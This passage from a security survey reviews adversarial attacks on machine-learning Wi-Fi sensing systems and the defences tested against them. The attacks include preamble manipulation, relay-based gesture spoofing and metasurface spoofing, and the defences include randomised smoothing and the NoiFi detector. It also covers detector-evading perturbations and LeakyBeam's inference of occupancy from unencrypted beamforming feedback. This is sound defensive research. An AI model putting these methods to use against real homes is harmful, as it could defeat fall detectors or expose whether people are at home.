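This attack, carried out with research radio boards, moved the estimated position close enough to a chosen spot in 71.6% of cases and far enough from the true one in 99.5%. The perturbation was about 18 dB below the signal. Li and colleagues do not cite this work. They seem to have added the use of the preamble against models that recognise activities and people, and training that works across many kinds of movement. These additions are substantial, but the claim to be first needs narrowing.

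The argument that these attacks are practical assumes a compromised router, but the over-the-air experiments did not use an ordinary router. Kim and colleagues say that commercial Wi-Fi chipsets do not let software change the preamble, and that open-source router firmware does not provide access to it either. On the hardware they describe, an attacker who controlled the router's firmware would therefore still be unable to alter the preamble. The chipset's manufacturer could add that ability, but so far the attacks have been demonstrated only with software radios.

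### A second team tries the method

In 2026, Kim and colleagues re-ran the method on other datasets and models to compare it with their own system, GRAW. They treat the attack as a privacy tool, with a router altering its own preambles so that a connected device cannot recognise what people nearby are doing. Zhang and colleagues alter training symbols for the same purpose. The two teams both have members at Rutgers University but share no authors.

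The method sometimes came close to GRAW, but its performance varied from one model to another. It also transferred poorly between rooms. When the researchers computed the pattern with a clear path between the devices and tested it without one, the pattern needed a perturbation-to-signal ratio above 5 dB to reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance. At 5 dB, the perturbation's amplitude is about 1.8 times the preamble's.

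This is far from the 0.05 limit in the original paper. Even the −4 dB at which GRAW halved accuracy over the air corresponds to a norm ratio of about 0.63, nearly 13 times as large. Several differences could contribute:

- The attackers in the re-run did not know the target model, whereas the 90.47% is a white-box result.
- The researchers had to resample the windows and adapt the method to several antennas.
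- Success in the re-run means a relative fall in accuracy, so a drop from 90% to 45% counts as 50%.
- The original patterns may have been larger than 0.05, for the reason given above.

So the re-run does not contradict the original white-box result, and it supports the impression from the black-box tests that an attack's success depends heavily on knowing the model and the room.

When the receiver has several antennas, GRAW has to approximate the change the attacker wants, because the same factor applies to every antenna. Suppose the correct CSI is 1 at each of two antennas, and the attacker wants to add 0.1 at the first and nothing at the second. No single factor can do this, so GRAW uses the closest achievable change, which adds 0.05 at both. In tests on recorded channels, this approximation was less than 1.9 dB worse than the result of a hypothetical transmitter that could alter each antenna's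 CSI separately.

GRAW also avoids having to find the window. It first computes perturbations for complete windows on a substitute model. A second network then learns to imitate them from only the five most recent CSI estimates, so it can compute each change as the packets go out. This spreads power more evenly over time, with fewer strong bursts that could damage the link.

In an over-the-air test with two antennas at each end, GRAW reduced accuracy by more than 50% at −4 dB while 99.7% of packets got through. At −3 dB, 96.3% got through. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier packet loss because the radios and links differ. For the re-run of the older method, the researchers calculated the effect on communication rather than measuring it. At the strength needed to reduce recognition to chance, 52.5% of the older method's values for individual subcarriers in one dataset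 and 19.7% in another were too strong for reliable communication, even with antenna combining, while none of GRAW's were.

The harm also depends on the activity. At −3 dB, GRAW reduced one model's accuracy almost to zero for falls but far less for running. An average success rate across activities can therefore hide missed falls, the most important error for someone who relies on a fall detector.

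Three members of the GRAW team published an earlier preamble attack in 2025. Their newer paper lists it among methods that need unrealistic assumptions, such as knowledge of the model or perfect synchronisation.

### Cancelling or detecting the change

To detect the attack, Li and colleagues suggest looking for unusual fluctuations in the CSI phase, using a trained classifier or statistics such as the variance, but they did not test this. In their equation, a positive α changes the amplitude of the CSI but not its phase, so the phase could reveal the attack only through side effects in the hardware. The idea also requires a usable phase measurement, which many sensing systems discard.

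Preprocessing can remove a constant factor. Suppose the software subtracts each subcarrier's average amplitude m within the window and divides by its standard deviation s. An altered preamble turns the amplitude h into αh, and the average and standard deviation into αm and αs:

(αh − αm)/(αs) = (h − m)/s

Apart from noise, the model receives the same input as before. However, it can no longer use differences in average amplitude or in the size of the swings, which may carry useful information. Factors that change within the window do not cancel out.

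A receiver could also compare the preamble with the data. After decoding a packet, it can reconstruct the data symbols the transmitter should have sent and use them to estimate the channel again. If the transmitter altered only the preamble, the estimate from the data is H and the estimate from the preamble is αH, so the mismatch reveals the change. This check would fail against the method of Xiao and colleagues, because scaling the whole packet distorts both estimates equally.

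Other defences work on the CSI alone. Kim and colleagues tested a filter that keeps only the main patterns of variation in the CSI. It weakened GRAW noticeably but had less effect on a simpler attack that also learns by imitation. *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?*, by Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, instead looks for the structure that distinguishes an optimised perturbation from ordinary noise.

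## Attacks by a separate transmitter

An attacker who controls neither the router nor the sensing device can still transmit from nearby. As described earlier, the attacker's signal z reaches the receiver through its own channel G and adds Gz/x to the CSI.

A separate transmitter must time its signal to overlap a preamble that lasts a few microseconds. The signal reaches the receiver through a channel the transmitter cannot measure directly, and it must be weak enough that the receiver can still decode the packet. A compromised router avoids most of these difficulties because it sends its false training symbols on schedule, and they pass through H like the rest of the packet.

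### Timing and the unknown channel

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, set out these difficulties most clearly. Suppose the attacker wants to add D to the CSI on the subcarrier at frequency f. The attacker sends xD/G̃, where G̃ is an estimate of G. Ignoring noise, the receiver then calculates

Ĥ = H + D · (G/G̃) · e^(j(φ − 2πfΔt))

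Here φ is the phase difference between the attacker's oscillator and the legitimate transmitter's, and Δt is the timing error. The attacker can't control φ or Δt. If H = 1, D = 0.1 and the estimate of G is perfect, the amplitude becomes 1.1 when the two parts are in phase, 1.005 when they are 90° apart and 0.9 when they are 180° apart.

The phase φ also drifts. With packets 10 ms apart, a frequency difference of 50 Hz, or one part in 100 million at 5 GHz, reverses the perturbation from one packet to the next. A timing error of 100 ns rotates the phase by about 1.6 full turns between the lowest and highest of 52 subcarriers, so a pattern meant to strengthen the signal across the whole band weakens it in parts.

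RAFA, an attack built by Liu, Xu and colleagues, repeats its perturbation continuously without trying to synchronise it. Some part of it therefore always overlaps the preamble, and a misaligned copy differs from an aligned one only by the phase term above. The algorithm searches for a universal perturbation that works well on average over many random values of φ and Δt.

Estimating G is the harder problem, because an error changes the perturbation's amplitude as well as its phase. RAFA relies on reciprocity, the principle that a radio path has the same effect in both directions. The attacker measures the channel using the beacons and replies the receiver sends, corrects for the difference in transmit power, and uses the result as G̃. The attacker cannot make this measurement if the receiver never transmits.

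The over-the-air test used FIRE, which predicts the channel from a base station to a client using the channel measured in the other direction. FIRE is not a sensing system, but it also feeds CSI to a neural network. A single-antenna software radio attacked a four-antenna router in a 10 × 7 m laboratory, with the client at 16 positions. The perturbation on each subcarrier was limited to 20% of the average CSI amplitude. RAFA lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of FIRE's predictions by about 4.1 dB. Gaussian noise lowered it by roughly half as much, as did a universal perturbation computed without regard to phase or channel.

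Optimisation therefore did no better than random noise until it accounted for the radio link, and most of RAFA's advantage came from estimating G. Li and colleagues found that attacks made at the transmitter lose much less effectiveness when moved from recorded CSI to over-the-air tests. FooLoc, Xiao and colleagues' preamble attack on localisation, had a targeted success rate of 73.0% on recorded CSI and 71.6% over the air, although the two tests used different radios.

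RAFA needed 13 to 30 seconds to compute a perturbation, and G has to stay roughly the same during that time. This is a bigger problem for sensing than for FIRE, because a person moving about the room changes part of G within a few hundredths of a second. The attack may still work if the static part of G dominates.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also attacked DLoc, a model that locates a device from the CSI at four access points. The attack raised the median error of 1.04 m by an average of 71 cm, compared with 2 cm for Gaussian noise. This is weaker evidence about radio attacks, because the researchers had no robot to repeat DLoc's measurements and trained the model on the public DLoc recordings instead.

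### Interference from another protocol

*IS-WARS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, published online in 2021) avoids the timing problem by using ZigBee, a low-power smart-home protocol that shares the 2.4 GHz band with Wi-Fi. A ZigBee packet lasts long enough to cover a whole Wi-Fi packet, including its preamble. A ZigBee channel is a tenth as wide as a 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel, so the attacker can use several channels at once to reach more subcarriers.

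The attacker has to know which Wi-Fi channel the system uses, and listens to the system's packets to see how the CSI responds. A search procedure then adjusts the ZigBee device's power, position and speed to find settings that change the CSI substantially but keep its condition number low. The condition number measures how much decoding can magnify a small error in the received signal. In the experiment each phone used one antenna, so the CSI on a subcarrier was a single number, whose condition number is always 1. It is therefore unclear what the condition number requirement contributed to the search.

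IS-WARS is not an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense, because the attacker chooses the strength and origin of the interference but does not design its waveform. The search also uses feedback from the CSI rather than the model's outputs.

The test took place in a 3 × 5 m room with two Nexus 5 phones 1.5 m apart. Ten volunteers supplied 25,000 seconds of CSI covering five activity labels. The attack reduced a neural network's accuracy from about 93% to 53%, which is still above the 20% expected by chance for five labels, although the paper describes it as close to random guessing. Resting was the easiest activity to disrupt, with 61.25% of samples misclassified, probably because the interference resembled slight movement.

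The most informative result compares the attacker with an ordinary ZigBee device:

| Added ZigBee source | Packets delivered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.63% | 93% |
| Ordinary device | 49.11% | 76% |
| Attacker | 84.10% | 53% |
| Both | 47.42% | 59% |

The ordinary device blocked far more packets but did less harm to recognition. Huang, Zhang and colleagues explain that the packets that got through were mostly those it had barely interfered with. Distorted CSI can therefore reduce accuracy more than heavy packet loss does. However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the search, because the ordinary device stayed in one place on one ZigBee channel and its figures are averages over powers from −21 to 10 dBm.

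The attacker's signal raised the average CSI amplitude more as the interference power increased, up to −9 dBm. Above that level, the effect shrank because the Wi-Fi transmitter waited for a quiet channel or the receiver discarded the damaged packets. In a separate test at eight power levels, packet delivery fell to as low as 79% and throughput fell by up to 11%. That link carried only about 40 kilobits per second, so the test gives little indication of how the interference would affect a video call.

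A stronger version of the attack moves the ZigBee device at 0.02 m/s to add a Doppler shift, a change in frequency caused by motion. The attacked features came closer to those of a wrong activity. But the shift at that speed is only 0.16 Hz, about a hundredth of the 16 Hz that a walker can produce at 2.4 GHz. The improvement more likely came from the device's changing position, which alters G.

### Imitating a gesture

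Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WiAdv*, create a false reflection. Their design uses a full-duplex radio, which can receive and transmit at the same time. It picks up the victim's packet and forwards it about 100 ns later with a changed phase. If B is the combined channel through the relay and A is the relay's amplification, the CSI becomes

Ĥ(t) = H(t) + A·B·e^(j2πf_D t)

The added term has the same form as the moving reflection described earlier, so rotating its phase at a constant rate f_D imitates steady movement.

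Forwarding solves the timing problem because the false path carries a copy of the packet itself. It should also do little damage to communication. The preamble and the data both take the extra path, so the channel estimate from the preamble is still correct for the data. However, Zhou and colleagues do not report packet loss or throughput.

The target was Widar3.0, which recognises six gestures from the Doppler shifts at six receivers. For each pair of gestures, such as a push that the attacker wants labelled as a slide, the attacker tries Doppler frequencies on recorded gestures and keeps the pattern that gives the desired label with the highest confidence. A "constant" attack, which uses one frequency throughout the gesture, found a pattern for 19 of the 30 pairs, with at most 20 queries each. A "greedy" attack, which chooses a frequency for each time slot in the gesture, found patterns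 for 28 pairs and needed about 53 queries on average.

Finely divided patterns worked on recordings but often failed when transmitted in a real room, because neighbouring frequencies blurred together. Favouring long slots in the search raised the success rate in physical tests from 26.19% to 73.81%.

Zhou and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker never sees the model's parameters. However, the attacker must still feed synthetic signals into the system and read its confidence scores. Someone who owned the same product might manage this, but a stranger outside the house probably could not.

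In tests with 15 volunteers in three rooms, the constant attack produced the chosen label 73.64% of the time and the greedy attack 70.35%. These averages leave out the pairs for which the search found no pattern. If those pairs count as failures and every pair has equal weight, the rates are about 47% and 66%. When nobody was gesturing, the attacks succeeded 77.2% and 75.0% of the time. The attacker usually transmitted 10 dB below the victim's transmitter, and success dropped sharply at 20 dB below.

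One successful imitation of "pushing and pulling" looked like an object that moved away for half a second and then stood still. Widar3.0 had learned a rule that separates its six gestures but does not require the input to be a physically plausible gesture.

The experiment did not test the hardest part of the attack, in which a relay has to receive the packet over the air while its own, much stronger transmission interferes with it. The researchers had no full-duplex radio, so they connected the attacking radio to the victim's transmitter by cable and delayed its signal. The cable gave the attacker a clean copy of the packet and a shared clock. A simulation suggested that extra reflections on the way to the relay would do little harm to the attack, but it did not test the self-interference.

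### One perturbation for several tasks

WiIntruder, the attack in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, uses reciprocity as RAFA does and targets models that the attacker has never seen. The researchers computed the perturbation on three models they had full access to, for gestures, breathing rate and user authentication. They gave the most weight to features that strongly influenced each model's decisions, because these are more likely to reflect what the person is doing, while others may be peculiar to one model.

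The search method, particle swarm optimisation, starts with many random patterns and repeatedly moves each one towards the best found so far. Each pattern has one value per subcarrier, and these values stay the same from packet to packet.

WiIntruder handles synchronisation less convincingly than RAFA. It models the timing error as one random phase that stays fixed across packets, and assumes that the victim's phase correction removes the oscillator error. But such a correction can remove only a phase shift common to the whole CSI, not the drift between the legitimate signal and the attacker's.

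In tests, the attack nevertheless reduced accuracy by 79.6 percentage points for gestures, 65.2 for breathing states, 68.3 for authentication and 78.4 for localisation. Gesture accuracy fell to 9.2%, close to the 6.7% expected by chance for 15 gestures. The localisation result is the most surprising, since no localisation model was used to create the perturbation. The victims' link consisted of research radio boards, and the attacker used a software radio with one antenna at eight positions in a meeting room and an office.

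The researchers repeated the attack without the module that handles desynchronisation. The paper is unclear about whether accuracy then fell by 58.1, 34.8, 39.5 and 60.4 points, or whether these figures are the module's contribution. Either way, the module added at least 18 points in every task.

The perturbation was capped at the largest variation that the person's movement caused, so it could be as strong as the changes the models were meant to recognise. The paper gives no packet loss or throughput figures, so it is hard to judge whether users would notice.

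WiIntruder switches between variants of its best pattern every 0.2 seconds to avoid detection. The variants come from a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations and another tries to tell them from originals. The best pattern alone reduced accuracy by nearly as much, with average differences of 0.8 to 2.1 points, so the switching mainly serves to conceal the attack. It does this poorly against a defender who has examples of the attack, since sensing models retrained on such examples detected more than 97% of the perturbations.

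### Jammers and reflecting surfaces

*A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) describes untargeted and targeted versions of an attack that uses interference to cause CSI loss. The attack appears to be the 2022 jamming attack by Jianwei Liu and colleagues. In the targeted version, the attacker presumably has to choose when the losses occur to produce a particular wrong label. If so, this is a real example of the chosen packet loss described earlier using an invented fall detector.

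*Wi-Spoof* (Sharma, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) also generates wireless signals to deceive Wi-Fi sensing. The attack in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) needs no transmission of its own because it uses a metasurface, a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves. Such a panel can create a false moving reflection, as WiAdv's relay was meant to do, without having to receive and transmit at the same time.

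The attack targets systems that estimate breathing from beamforming feedback, a description of the channel that one Wi-Fi device sends to help another aim its signal. Devices send this feedback unencrypted, so an attacker can read the same data as the victim. The researchers spoofed three published breathing estimators on off-the-shelf Wi-Fi devices. They also copied the reflections of physical objects without knowing anything about the sensing system. Creating false reflections is therefore practical without a cable to the victim's transmitter, at least for motion as slow as breathing.

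### Comparing the attacks

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes classify FooLoc, WiAdv and the attack by Li and colleagues all as signal injection. The table separates them by the attacker's position, which determines whether timing and G are a problem. The table includes the earlier preamble attacks but leaves out RAFA's result on DLoc.

| Attack | Task | Attacker's position | Knowledge needed | Attacker's hardware | Reported success | Effect on communication |
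|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-WARS, Huang, Zhang and colleagues | Activities | Separate device | Wi-Fi channel and overheard CSI | ZigBee board | Accuracy from 93% to 53% | Delivery from 87.63% to 84.10% |
| WiAdv, Zhou and colleagues | Gestures | Relay, emulated by cable | Labels and confidence scores from queries | Software radio | 73.64% on 19 pairs, 70.35% on 28 (targeted) | Not reported |
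| WiIntruder, *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* | Gestures, breathing, identity, location | Separate device | Three other models; channel to the receiver | Software radio | Accuracy down 65.2 to 79.6 points | Not reported |
| RAFA on FIRE, Liu, Xu and colleagues | Channel prediction | Separate device | The model or a substitute; channel to the receiver | Software radio and CSI receiver | Prediction quality down 4.1 dB | Spectral efficiency down 26.85%, which was the aim |
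| *Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* | Breathing | Reflecting panel | Unencrypted beamforming feedback | Metasurface | Three estimators spoofed | Attacker sends no signal of its own |
| FooLoc, Xiao and colleagues | Device location | The client itself | Full model, own location, CSI from the access point | Research radio board | 71.6% targeted, 99.5% untargeted | None in theory, as the scaling cancels |
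| Li and colleagues | Activities, identity | The transmitter | Full model and clean CSI | Software radio | 90.47% and 83.83% (targeted) | Packet loss from 14.24% to 16.23% |
| GRAW, Kim and colleagues | Activities | The transmitter | A substitute model | Software radio | Accuracy more than halved at −4 dB | 99.7% of packets delivered |

The success rates cannot be ranked because they measure different things. WiAdv's 73.64% includes only attacks that produced the label the attacker wanted, whereas the 40-point loss in IS-WARS reflects any wrong label. FooLoc's rates depend on distances the researchers chose. A targeted attack counts as successful if the estimated position falls within a set radius of the target spot, so a larger radius gives a higher rate.

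The attackers also had unequal advantages. The IS-WARS attacker never queried the model, Li and colleagues had full knowledge of their model, and the WiAdv attacker had a cable to the transmitter. WiIntruder's signal could be as strong as the effect of the person's movement, while FooLoc changed each amplitude by at most 15%.

The effects on communication are also hard to compare. The links used in IS-WARS and by Li and colleagues were both losing many packets before the attacks began, so neither result shows how the same attack would affect a reliable link.

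## Defences that train with noise or examine it

The attacks described so far all work because a model's output is much more sensitive to small input changes in some directions than in others. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are meant to reduce this sensitivity. NoiFi, a detector published in 2026, leaves the model unchanged and checks each window for signs of an attack.

### Adversarial training

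Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. For each batch of windows, the training software attacks the network in its current state. It searches for the perturbation δ, within a size limit, that most increases the loss L, a measure of the network's error. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on x + δ, using the correct label y. The new weights have new weak points, so the software computes fresh perturbations for the next batch. Training therefore looks for the weights that give

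min_θ average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ r‖x‖ ]

where f_θ is the network and r is the norm ratio defined earlier.

The method does not guarantee robustness, because a network that resists the attack used in training may still fail against a stronger one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed robust in tests.

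### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing trains an ordinary network on windows with added Gaussian noise so that it can classify noisy windows. To classify a new window, the software makes many copies and adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each one. It runs all the copies through the network and outputs the most frequent label, or abstains if no label has a clear lead.

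The vote changes slowly as the window changes, because the noisy copies of two similar windows are spread over almost the same region. Cohen and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the leading label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The winning label stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

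Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. R is the certified radius.

If σ is 0.25 and a network labels 90% of the noisy copies "fall" and 10% "sitting", the certified radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. The proof uses the least favourable network with this vote, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, 0.32 from the window. After a perturbation of length 0.2, the window is still 0.12 from the boundary, and the network still labels about 68% of the noisy copies "fall". Any other network with the same original vote would label at least that share "fall".

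The software has to estimate p_A by counting votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. With 900 of only 1,000 votes for "fall", the bound would be about 0.87 and the radius about 0.28. Even when all n copies agree, the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), where α is the accepted chance of error. For 100,000 copies and an α of 0.001, this limit is about 3.8σ.

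On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method correctly classified 49% of test images with a guarantee up to a radius of 0.5, which is enough to change a single pixel by half its range. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single noisy copy such as a window released with privacy noise.

### Results for activities and identities

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes applied both defences to the five architectures from their benchmark. For adversarial training, they took the finished networks and trained them for another 20 epochs (passes through the data) on perturbations at 20 dB. For smoothing, they trained with noise at 20 dB. They then attacked the defended networks at 10 dB, using twice as many steps and random starts as in their earlier white-box tests. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under this attack, and certified accuracy is the share of windows with a correct, guaranteed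 label. The averages, in per cent, were:

| | NTU-Fi activities | NTU-Fi identity | CSI-Bench activities | CSI-Bench identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, clean accuracy | 95.2 | 95.8 | 84.4 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training, robust accuracy | 36.3 | 99.9 | 9.0 | 98.5 |
| Smoothing, clean accuracy | 93.7 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 99.6 |
| Smoothing, robust accuracy | 28.6 | 97.8 | 22.5 | 99.8 |
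| Smoothing, certified accuracy | 82.1 | 82.5 | 39.1 | 86.1 |

Neither defence protects activity recognition well at this strength. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that smoothing gives the strongest overall security, but the evidence for this is weak. Adversarial training did better on NTU-Fi activities, and the robust accuracies of both defences there have standard deviations of about 41 percentage points across architectures. The test also put adversarial training at a disadvantage, because a 10 dB perturbation has 3.2 times the amplitude of the 20 dB ones used in training. A network trained at 10 dB might have been more robust, though probably less accurate on clean data.

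The paper also gives no results for undefended networks under the same attack, so it is unclear how much either defence helped. In the earlier white-box tests, attacks at 10 dB succeeded against about 59% of activity windows in both datasets, but that average includes the weaker, constrained attacks.

The defences probably contributed little to the high identity scores, because attacks on identification at 10 dB had rarely succeeded even without them. The identity scores must also use a different definition, because robust accuracy is higher than clean accuracy in all four cases. That would be impossible if both counted correct labels, since an attacker can leave a misclassified window alone. Robust accuracy for identity may instead count every window that the attacker failed to get classified as a chosen identity, including those the network had already misclassified.

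### Why certified accuracy exceeds robust accuracy

On NTU-Fi activities, smoothing had a certified accuracy of 82.1% but a robust accuracy of 28.6%. The two figures refer to perturbations of very different sizes, so they are consistent even though no attack should be able to change a guaranteed label.

An NTU-Fi window has 85,500 values. If they have unit variance, the window's norm is √85,500, or about 292, and an attack perturbation at 10 dB has a norm of about 92. That is more than 150 times the mean certified radius of 0.59, which is the average size of perturbation the guarantee covers.

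This calculation depends on the units, which Gopalakrishnan and Hailes do not state. They normalise the amplitudes of each subcarrier, which suggests unit variance. But their smoothing formula sets negative values to zero after adding the noise. That makes sense for raw amplitudes, which are never negative, but would erase about half of a normalised window. The radius of 0.59 is also too large for the stated noise. At unit variance, noise at 20 dB has a σ of 0.1, so the radius is 5.9σ. Certifying it with 99.9% confidence would take nearly four billion noisy copies of each window.

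The explanation does not depend on the units. Noise at 20 dB has a tenth of the window's norm, ‖x‖, spread over 85,500 values, so σ is 0.1‖x‖/√85,500. With 100,000 copies, the largest certifiable radius is 3.8σ, or 0.0013‖x‖. The attack's norm is 0.316‖x‖, about 240 times as large. Certified accuracy here shows only that the labels stay the same under perturbations far weaker than the attack.

The mean radius was 0.59 on three of the four datasets and barely varied between architectures. Most certified windows had probably reached the maximum radius that σ and the number of copies allow, so the radius is little help in judging which network is more robust.

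### Results for gestures

Yin and colleagues had more success defending their gesture network on SignFi, the dataset of 276 signs. For adversarial training, they used perturbations at 30 dB from either the fast gradient sign method or four-step projected gradient descent. For smoothing, they added noise with half the signal's power, or 3 dB below it. White-box attacks at 33 dB then had these success rates, in per cent:

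| Attack | No defence | Trained on fast gradient sign | Trained on projected gradient descent | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 61.4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Projected gradient descent | 89.5 | 14.8 | 13.6 | 29.1 |
| DeepFool | 91.2 | 74.9 | 45.6 | 13.8 |

The DeepFool row shows the main weakness of adversarial training. Neither network was trained on DeepFool, and it succeeded against both far more often than the gradient attacks did. Smoothing was more consistent across attacks. These tests were easier than those of Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, because the attacks were weaker than the perturbations used in training.

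Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean signs from 98.6% to 93.1% with the fast gradient sign method and to 86.7% with projected gradient descent. Stronger training perturbations reduced accuracy further. At 23 dB, the network trained with projected gradient descent recognised only 0.22% of clean signs, below the 0.36% expected by chance. With smoothing, accuracy was 98.8% even though the noise was much stronger, which fits the earlier result that random noise rarely pushes a window towards a boundary.

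Both defences also cut the success rate from around 90% to about 2% for universal perturbations from another building. But the attacker's surrogate was an undefended network. An attacker who expected the defence could train the surrogate in the same way, which Yin and colleagues did not test.

The smoothed network certified 70.1% of samples against perturbations at 43 dB. For a sample to be certified at this level, the network must give the same label to at least 91% of its noisy copies. The certificates do not cover the attacks at 33 dB, which had ten times the energy. Still, the stronger noise brings the guarantee much closer to the attacks than in the other study. With 100,000 copies, the strongest perturbation that can be certified is at about 34 dB, compared with about 58 dB for noise at 20 dB on NTU-Fi. Adding even more noise did not help, because the network made more mistakes on the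 noisy copies. When the noise had as much power as the signal, the share certified at 43 dB fell to 48%.

Smoothing is quick to train but slow to run, because every window has to pass through the network many times. Yin and colleagues report a training time of about nine minutes, compared with three to four hours for adversarial training. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes estimate that a small edge device needs 446 milliseconds to classify one NTU-Fi activity window with LeNet and 1.12 milliseconds with the MLP. A vote over 100 copies, processed one after another, would take about 45 seconds with LeNet and a tenth of a second with the MLP.

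### Scrambling the noise

An optimised perturbation works only if its values are in the right places, and NoiFi, the detector by Shahriar and colleagues, relies on this. Shuffling the values keeps their sizes but makes the perturbation close to random noise. In the linear model described earlier, shuffling would reduce the typical effect by a factor of √d, or about 212 for a window of 45,000 values.

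The detector first has to separate the noise from the signal. It uses a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore clean CSI from noisy copies. The difference between the window and its restored version is the extracted noise. NoiFi shuffles this noise to make five scrambled versions, then feeds the original noise and each scrambled version into the sensing model. It takes 512 feature values from the model's second-to-last layer in each case. If τ is the set of features from the original noise and τᵢ the set from scrambled version i, the anomaly score is the average distance between them:

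score = (1/5) Σ ‖τ − τᵢ‖

Shuffling should change the features much less for ordinary noise than for an optimised perturbation. NoiFi therefore reports an attack if its score for this change exceeds a threshold set on clean data.

The researchers tested NoiFi on two datasets: UT-HAR, which covers seven human activities, and RoboFiSense, which covers eight movements of a robotic arm. They used four attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and universal perturbations, and computed 100 perturbations for each, either on the target model or on a smaller surrogate.

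The main measure was AUROC, the probability that an attacked window gets a higher anomaly score than a benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. NoiFi's AUROC ranged from 0.93 to 1.00. The lowest value came from a test on the robot data that used a different architecture, ResNet.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks when false alarms have to be rare. With fewer than 1% false alarms, NoiFi detected only 45% of the fast gradient sign attacks on UT-HAR. Shahriar and colleagues note that some of these perturbations were too weak to be properly adversarial. But 72% of the white-box ones fooled the model, so at least 27% must have fooled it undetected. NoiFi caught 99% or more of the other white-box attacks on UT-HAR. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high for continuous use, since a system that classifies a window every three seconds would raise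 up to 288 false alarms a day.

The choice of benign noise favours the detector. In the main tests, this noise consisted of attack perturbations that the researchers had already shuffled, so shuffling them again changes little. Real disturbances often have structure. A change in receiver gain, for example, affects all subcarriers in a packet together, and shuffling would destroy that pattern. In separate tests with artificial noise, NoiFi still distinguished one iterative attack from isolated spikes with an AUROC of 0.986 and from short bursts with 0.979. NoiSec, an earlier detector from largely the same team, scored 0.936 and 0.904. On UT-HAR, however, NoiSec did slightly better than NoiFi against three of the four surrogate attacks and equally well against the other.

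### Attackers who know the detector

Shahriar and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how NoiFi works. This attacker looks for a perturbation that increases the model's error but keeps the anomaly score low, and a weight w sets how much staying hidden matters. Because the shuffling is random, the attacker averages each step over ten sets of shuffles. For each window, the attacker prepares ten candidate perturbations and, among those that fool the model, uses the one with the lowest anomaly score.

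On UT-HAR, the attack succeeded less often as w increased, while NoiFi's AUROC stayed close to 1. Trying to hide the perturbation from the detector therefore seems to make the attack less harmful.

However, the attacker in this test does not use full knowledge of the defence. The attack calculates the anomaly score from the perturbation itself, while NoiFi calculates it from the noise that the autoencoder extracts. A stronger attacker would include the autoencoder in the search and look for perturbations that it treats as part of the signal, so that little of them remains in the extracted noise. Smooth perturbations that resemble a natural channel would be good first candidates.

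The researchers left out attacks that work only by querying the model, because these are too slow to respond to live CSI; one needed 37 seconds per window. But an attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance, so slowness does not rule out a universal version of these attacks that also evades NoiFi.

### Radio attacks and lost packets

All the results in this section come from altered stored data, and Yin and colleagues leave over-the-air tests to future work. The retraining against WiIntruder described earlier is the closest to a radio test of this kind of defence, because the researchers transmitted that attack over the air.

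Existing certificates would not cover the radio attacks even if they carried over perfectly. A perturbation at 43 dB has a norm ratio of 0.007. Li and colleagues' nominal limit for their preamble attack is 0.05, about seven times as large, and GRAW's ratio at −4 dB is about 90 times as large.

None of the three studies tested packet loss. In principle, smoothing's guarantee applies to any kind of change to a window, including a missing packet, but the certified radius is far too small to cover one. Each packet contributes 342 values to an NTU-Fi window. If those values have unit variance and the software replaces them with the mean, the window typically moves by √342, or about 18, while the certified radius is 0.59. Interpolation would usually make the change smaller, but not during a long burst of losses.

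The methods described earlier for recovering lost packets deal with random or accidental loss. Adversarial training could in principle cover deliberate loss by searching, at each training step, for the packets whose removal does the most damage. NoiFi might react to packet loss by mistake, because a badly filled gap leaves an error concentrated in one part of the window, and shuffling would spread that error out.

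## How privacy noise is added to Wi-Fi sensing data, and how much is needed

Privacy noise is a random change to sensing data that limits what a recipient can learn about the people in the room. One thing to hide is whether anyone is at home. LeakyBeam, an attack presented in *Lend Me Your Beam* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), infers this from beamforming feedback, the unencrypted channel reports that phones and laptops send to an access point. The attacker needs only a laptop outside the house and free packet-capture software. When someone moves, the reported channel fluctuates, so LeakyBeam compares the variance over ten reports with a threshold. If it detects no movement, it searches a spectrogram for the steady rhythm of breathing.

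In tests with eight access points and nine room layouts, LeakyBeam detected an occupant 82.7% of the time and recognised an empty home 96.7% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was still about 88% at 20 metres. A detector using CSI that the attacker measured directly was no better than chance at 5 metres. Walls weaken a radio signal, but a feedback report that arrives intact contains the same numbers wherever the attacker receives it. *Path to Diversity* (2026) lists keystrokes among the things these reports can also reveal.

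People may also share sensing data on purpose. A home device might send features to a cloud service that recognises activities, and the service could use the same features to work out who lives there. Yilmaz and colleagues add noise to protect against this second use.

### What differential privacy guarantees

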